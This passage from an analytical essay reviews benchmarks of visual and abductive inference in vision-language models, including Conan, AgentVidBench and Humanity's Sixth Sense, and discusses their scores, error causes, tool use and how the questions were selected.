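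All six systems ended between 76.6 and 78.8 per cent, however far apart they had started, probably because the same language model makes the final decision for all of them. The method therefore shows that a language model can weigh an update against a hypothesis reasonably well, but it provides less evidence about whether vision-language models have learned to do so.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to write updates of a requested kind, and GPT-4o classified the results. With the method, between 53 and 65 per cent of the updates matched the request. The most common failure, in 24 to 29 per cent of all updates, was writing a strengthener when asked for a weakener. If half the requests were for weakeners, as in the dataset, about half of the attempted weakeners supported the hypothesis instead. The opposite mistake occurred in only 4 to 7 per cent of updates. GPT-4o judged from a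 description of the video and will have made some errors, but the imbalance is large. It matters because a model that has trouble imagining evidence against a hypothesis will also have trouble knowing what evidence to look for.

### Choosing where to look

In all these tests, someone else chooses which evidence comes next, whereas a detective has to look for it. To study this kind of search, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reasoning in an Open-World Environment*, built a simulated world called Conan. It is a flat map of 64 by 64 squares, similar to the game Minecraft, with trees, animals, monsters and tools. One program, the vandal, carries out a random task, such as getting a diamond, while trying to stay alive. Its actions can leave 32 kinds of traces. A second program, the detective, then enters the map and answers a question with four options.

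The detective sees only the 9 by 9 squares around it, about 2 per cent of the map. There are 100,000 questions about 10,000 scenes. Questions about intention concern a single trace, such as what the vandal made on a particular table. Those about the goal concern the whole task, and those about survival include why the vandal died.

Xu and colleagues divide the detective's work between an explorer and a vision-language model. The explorer searches for up to 500 steps, and the vision-language model then answers from 30 frames of what the explorer saw. The explorer was trained by reinforcement learning. It earned 1 point for each new trace, 2 if the trace was closely related to the question, and 100 for finding all of them, and it lost 0.1 points for each step.

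The comparison below replaces this learned explorer with an "ideal" one that knows the path the vandal took. Guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Answering model | Explorer | Intention | Goal | Survival | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | Learned | 32.9% | 25.0% | 24.5% | 28.8% |
| Basic network | Ideal | 64.0% | 78.4% | 58.1% | 66.1% |
| FrozenBiLM (DeBERTa version) | Learned | 82.9% | 43.1% | 52.2% | 65.3% |
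| FrozenBiLM (DeBERTa version) | Ideal | 87.7% | 71.8% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| Flamingo-Mini | Learned | 86.2% | 43.3% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
| Flamingo-Mini | Ideal | 85.8% | 47.8% | 56.6% | 69.0% |

Better exploration helped most with questions about the goal, which depend on traces scattered across the map. With the ideal explorer, even the basic network overtook the others on these questions. No real detective could achieve all of this gain, because the ideal explorer follows the vandal's path, which also reveals the order of events.

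Good evidence did not always lead FrozenBiLM to the right goal. With the ideal explorer, its accuracy rose from 36 to 96 per cent on "get wood" but fell from 38 to 4 per cent on "make a stone sword". Perhaps several tools leave similar traces. Xu and colleagues give a simpler example of this ambiguity, in which a felled tree may mean that the vandal wanted either wood or apples.

That case also shows a limit of the explorer's reward, which is given only for finding traces. Suppose a felled tree makes "build a table" and "collect apples" equally probable. Checking for a table would help to decide between them, but finding a second felled tree would not. If a table builder leaves a visible table 90 per cent of the time and an apple collector does so 5 per cent of the time, then finding a table raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.95, and finding none lowers it to 0.10.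 The explorer gets no reward for establishing that there is no table, although this is nearly as informative as finding one.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that exploring and reasoning should guide each other, but in their system the explorer finishes before the answering model starts, so no hypothesis directs the search or changes because of it. They separated the two because it is hard to tell which early steps led to a correct answer much later, and because training both together takes a lot of computation.

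They also tried a method called Abduction from Deduction. It first reconstructs the states $S$ that the vandal passed through, and then asks which goal $g$ would have led a competent vandal through them:

$$P(g \mid S) \propto \prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$ is the probability that a vandal with goal $g$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and all goals start equally probable. If three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for a table builder and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for an apple collector, the products are 0.24 and 0.015, and the posterior probability of the table builder is 0.94.

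In practice, the team trained a network to approximate this calculation from simulated examples, and used a single reconstruction of the states instead of weighing several. This raised the overall score of one version of FrozenBiLM from 61.0 to 66.0 per cent but did not change the scores of the other two pretrained models. None of the three improved on questions about the goal, because the explorer had missed most of the actions needed to infer it.

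### Going back to the video

Conan's models are small and old, but newer systems have related problems with real video. *AgentVidBench* (2026) tests models on questions that require several pieces of evidence. Models that answered in a single pass made unsupported claims 47 times per 100 questions. An agent that could search the video for clips most often failed by stopping before it had covered enough of the video, which happened 43 times per 100 questions.

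One remedy is to have the system re-examine the evidence when its findings conflict. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *A Skill-augmented Agentic Framework and Benchmark for Multi-Video Understanding*, built an agent in which a language model plans the work and calls tools that describe clips, track objects or search subtitles. When the tools' outputs conflict, for example about how many objects are in a scene, the agent returns to the video until it has resolved the conflict. It had the best average accuracy of the systems compared on 11 tasks, one of which was defeasible entailment, and it did worse without the conflict check.

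A conflict check doesn't help if every clip the agent has retrieved fits its first hypothesis, so the agent has to search deliberately for contrary evidence. The best agent in *AgentVidBench* covered 64 per cent of the steps that involved ruling something out and 56 per cent of the verification steps.

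## How current models compare with people

Many of the video tests above used models from 2024 or earlier. The broadest recent comparison is *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which the companies Scale AI and Elorian published in October 2026. It tests whether a model can work out what an image or video implies but does not show. People answered 93.1 per cent of its questions correctly, while the best of the 25 vision-language models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 per cent correctly.

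### The questions and the scoring

The test has 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about videos without sound. Half of the videos last less than 76 seconds, and the longest lasts 28 minutes. The questions fall into four domains:

| Domain | What the model has to infer | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cause | What happened earlier, what is causing the present event, what comes next | 134 | 97.0% | 58.2% |
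| Space and objects | What is hidden, what fits, what is in reach, what someone else can see | 176 | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social understanding | Intentions, beliefs, roles and unwritten rules | 110 | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Context | Patterns in a scene and the consequences of changing it | 102 | 89.2% | 55.6% |

Each model answered every question three times in its own words, and its score is the average. For each question, an annotator wrote a reference answer and one or more criteria, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. About 71 per cent of the questions have a single criterion. In one video, a woman takes objects from other workers. According to the reference answer, she is inspecting them and hands each one back. One run of GPT-6 Astra correctly called her an inspector but left out that she returns the objects, so it scored zero.

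OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came second with 46.6 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 41.6. Scale Labs, Scale AI's leaderboard site, later listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4 per cent. The margins of error are about four points, so Argon and GPT-6 Astra are effectively tied. Videos were harder than images for 23 of the 25 models in the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8 per cent on the videos with at most 10 frames of each, and 51.7 per cent with up to 500.

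### Reconstructing past events

Fifty of the questions ask what happened before the image or video, and these are the closest to abduction. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives an example in which the model must say from which side of the frame a traveller with two dogs entered a landscape painting. The reference answer is the bottom edge, found by following the track he is walking on back. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had three tries each and chose the lower left every time, which is close to the reference answer but wrong by that standard.

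The paper gives scores on these 50 questions for three models, at different settings for how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 48% | 64% | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 48% | not run |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 44% | 44% | 42% | not run | not run |

The paper has no separate human score for past events, but people scored 97.0 per cent on the whole domain of time and cause. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 54 per cent on past events over the five settings, the same as on the full test, so past events do not seem unusually hard for it.

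GPT-6 Astra's fall from 64 to 50 per cent, which the team takes as a sign that more deliberation can hurt, could easily be chance, because it amounts to seven questions and the model answered each question only once per reasoning setting. Over all 522 questions, going from the lowest to the highest setting raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 11 points, Claude Opus 5.5's by 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 3. Even GPT-6 Astra's gain was small compared with its distance from the human score.

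### What a blind control can show

As with the questions about car accidents, a blind control can show how much a model could guess. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6 to 6.6 per cent without the images and videos. In this blind test, it got 67 questions right at least once in three attempts, but only four of them every time. Most of these correct answers were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat passed in front of another boat or behind it.

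In one of the successes, GPT-6 Astra abduced the answer from the question alone. The question asked what had recently created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" were enough evidence for the model to answer, correctly, that it was probably a flash flood or a flow of mud and debris. It then described torn banks and uprooted trees that it could not have seen.

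In the blind run, the team also told the model to admit when it lacked the information to answer and not to guess, an instruction they do not list for the normal runs. GPT-6 Astra sometimes guessed anyway, but a model that always answered would probably have scored higher than 6.6 per cent on questions with two possible answers. A blind control should require an answer if it is meant to measure how much can be guessed.

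Even a good blind control does not show whether a model uses the decisive detail in an image, such as the dry roofs above a wet street. Testing this requires pairs of scenes that differ only in that detail. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* has no such pairs, because each question comes with its own image or video.

### Errors of seeing and errors of inference

A reasoner can reach a wrong explanation from wrong facts or from right ones. Someone who mistakes dry roofs for wet ones and infers rain has reasoned well from a mistaken observation. To find out which error was more common, the team had Claude Opus 5 assign one main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models.

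| Group | Cause | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing (53%) | Misidentified an object, a person or someone's role | 19.9% |
| | Misjudged size, distance or fit | 12.2% |
| | Misread which way something faces | 12.0% |
| | Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 9.1% |
| Inferring what is not visible (41%) | Missed the decisive clue | 21.3% |
| | Misread a movement or the order of events | 7.9% |
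| | Misjudged a hidden quantity from its traces | 7.4% |
| | Misread an intention, feeling or relationship | 4.4% |
| Logic (5%) | Wrong viewpoint, line of sight or consequence | 5.3% |

The low share for logic seems fairly reliable, but the split between seeing and inferring depends on how the team classified the two largest causes. The clues that models missed were often visible, so missing them could count as an error of seeing, which would raise that group's share to 74 per cent. But a viewer has to infer a person's role, so the misidentifications could count as errors of inferring, which would lower the share for seeing to 33 per cent.

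Claude Opus 5 also assigned the causes without access to the images, using only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. That is enough when a model claims that a plough's chains hang slack and the reference describes them as taut, but often not when the model's answer is an explanation. When asked which team had probably won a rugby match, for example, Claude Opus 5 itself chose the losing side because it took a kneeling player in white for a beaten man. The reference mentions other players in white raising their arms. The model may have overlooked them, or noticed them but given them too little weight.

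Models from different companies often fail in the same way. On questions that at least five models got wrong, typically 80 per cent of those models were labelled as failing for the same reason. Some of this agreement may come from the labelling, since the question and the reference answer are the same for every model. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual abilities, also found shared weaknesses. Eight models had three attempts at each of 2,876 questions, and all eight failed every attempt at 461 of them (16 per cent). The team later added GPT-6 Astra.

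Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, provide better evidence that seeing is a main source of error, because the model that labelled their errors did have the images. The test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting. A second labelling model put the figure at 72 per cent. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, the share of question groups it answered reliably rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual questions.

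These percentages depend on the questions. Kelly and colleagues chose simple tasks that at least one model had failed, and more than half of the tasks include an image, so errors of seeing were bound to be common. Harder abductions could produce more errors of inference. In Black Swan, one model still had about two thirds of its gap to people after people described the videos for it, though that was a small model from 2024. Giving current models written descriptions of everything visible in the *Humanity's Sixth Sense* questions would show more directly how much of their gap comes from seeing.

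### Letting models look more closely

As a possible remedy, the team also ran four models on 388 of the questions inside Claude Code or Codex, programs in which a model can write and run its own code. The models used code to crop and enlarge images and to pick out frames from videos.

| Model | Program | Single answer | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 30.8% | 51.3% |
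| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 41.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 54.4% | 59.3% |

Tools improved accuracy on questions about past events more than on almost any other kind. Across the four models, accuracy on 38 of these questions rose from 34.9 to 55.3 per cent. The tools helped most where the evidence was visible but small or brief. In one twenty-minute film, a man approaches a couple, and the question is what he noticed. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra answered that the woman was looking at him through her opera glasses. With tools, it arranged frames into a sheet marked with times, found the right ten seconds, enlarged those frames and saw that she had dropped her handkerchief.

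The reviewers were supposed to reject any question that an enlarged crop would immediately answer. The gains suggest that some questions came close to being that easy, and that the models' first explanations often failed because the models had missed evidence. But the models run in Claude Code also wrote 12 to 14 times as much reasoning as they did without it, so part of their improvement may come from the longer reasoning.

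Closer inspection can also make a wrong answer more convincing. One question asked where a light bulb would land if it fell from above a bald man. Claude Opus 5 first answered, correctly, that it would land behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's position in the image, drew a vertical line down from it, and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It considered that the bulb might hang behind him but rejected the idea because it misread the light on his face. Because enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth, tools hardly changed the number of errors the four models made by mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space (102 without tools and 101 with them).

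Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which uses scientific images and also gives models tools, has a similar result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per question as GPT-6.1 Sol, but they scored 60 and 59 per cent respectively.

### The newest models

A search found no scores on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon or Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in late October and November 2026. Kelly and colleagues did score these four models on another test. They wrote four versions of each question and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly, four times in a row. The table compares these scores with those of the eight models tested on both.

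| Model | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Reliable on visual questions | Reliable on mathematical and rule-following questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 55.4% | 66.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 73.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6% | 67.9% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6% | 51.5% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6% | 42.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8% | 30.5% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 31.9% | 29.2% | 69.6% |
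| GPT-6 Luna | 21.0% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | none found | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | none found | 77.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | none found | 69.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | none found | 62.4% | 83.3% |

The eight models rank in nearly the same order on inference as on visual questions, but their order on mathematical and rule-following questions matches almost as well. The stronger models may simply be better at everything, rather than better at inference because of better vision.

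The best scores so far on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* probably understate what models could do in December 2026, because the newest models are better at simple visual questions. Claude Fable's reliability on these questions doubled between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra now gets about nine in ten of the question groups right every time. Nobody has shown that this improvement carries over to inference, so it is unknown how much higher the newest models would score.

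### How far the human lead depends on the questions

Annotators wrote 3,466 questions for *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and only 522 (15 per cent) passed three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected many questions because the answers were plainly visible. They also had to agree unanimously on the answer to each question they kept, which favours questions on which people do well. In Sherlock, where most of the candidate inferences seemed reasonable, people ranked pairs of them the same way only 71 per cent of the time.

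Choosing questions by human agreement can raise the human score without making the questions easier for models. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate questions, and 80.3 per cent of the answers were correct. After the team dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly, the human score was 90.8 per cent. On the remaining questions, models did no better where all four people had been right (89 per cent) than where only three had (93 per cent).

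The filter's effect may be smaller in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where reviewers judged the questions, than in the study by Kelly and colleagues, which used the same answers both to choose questions and to score people. Even if the effect were ten points there too, people would still lead GPT-6 Astra by about 30 points. So the filter probably exaggerates the human lead but cannot account for most of it.

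GPT-6.2 Astra did better than people on Kelly and colleagues' final questions. It answered 97.8 per cent correctly on a single attempt, against 90.8 per cent for people, although people answered only one of the four versions of each question.

Twenty annotators provided the human baseline in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, with one answer per question. They said they were unsure about 63 questions but still got 85.7 per cent of these right, compared with 94.1 per cent of the rest. This fits the claim that people can make such inferences without being confident in them. But the accuracy may also reflect assumptions shared by the annotators who wrote, reviewed and answered the questions. The paper treats its questions about beliefs and intentions as measuring agreement with annotators, because nobody can check what the people in the pictures were thinking.

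Claude Opus 5 graded the answers. To check that its grades were reliable, the team had GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash also grade the answers of five models. All three graders agreed on 95.2 per cent of the answers and ranked the five models in the same order. GPT-5.6 Terra was the strictest, by about 2.4 points. After adjustment for each grader's general leniency, Claude Opus 5 scored its own answers 0.4 points lower than expected, so it showed no sign of favouring itself.

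This audit is good evidence that the graders applied the criteria consistently. It does not test the reference answers, because all three graders were told to accept them as correct and none saw the images. In Kelly and colleagues' audit, a model that did see the images judged that 3 per cent of the answers marked wrong might be defensible. If the same were true of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra's score would rise by only a point or two.

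### Intuition and the weighing of explanations

The team defines an intuitive inference as fast, automatic and based on everyday experience, even if the person cannot easily explain the reasons for it. Weighing rival explanations, by contrast, may be slow and deliberate. Both can produce the same answer, so a test that scores only the answer cannot show which one was used.

Many of the questions also do not ask for an explanation. The 50 about past events and the 33 about the cause of a present event clearly do. The 51 about people's beliefs and intentions and the 58 about hidden things arguably do too, which would bring the total to 192, or 37 per cent of the test. Most of the others ask the model to predict what will happen, judge whether something fits or is within reach, or imagine a scene from another position. The gap of about 40 points between people and the best models therefore reflects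 visual inference in general, not only abduction.

Even the questions that ask for an explanation give a model little chance to compare rival explanations. The team included only questions whose answer, in the reviewers' judgement, a viewer of the scene could not avoid. Peirce's torn sheet of paper would qualify, but a wet street with several plausible causes would not. The test therefore measures whether a model can find the one good explanation, but hardly measures whether it can judge how much better one explanation is than another.

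One of the questions about past events does have several plausible answers. It asks what caused the heap of rubble, including gravestones, shown in a picture. GPT-6 Astra answered that an earthquake had "likely" toppled the stones, while the reference answer is that the picture does not reveal the cause. Lipton's requirement that the best explanation also be good enough would support the reference answer. But GPT-6 Astra hedged its answer, and an earthquake may well be the best available guess. All-or-nothing scoring gives zero to both a cautious guess and a confident error. A test of abduction should instead reward a model for assigning a suitable probability to each cause.

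Abductive questions are hard to keep in a test that requires people to agree on the answers. Kelly and colleagues planned a category for finding the most likely outcome from evidence and telling probability from certainty, but none of its questions passed their checks for human agreement, clear wording and correct reference answers.
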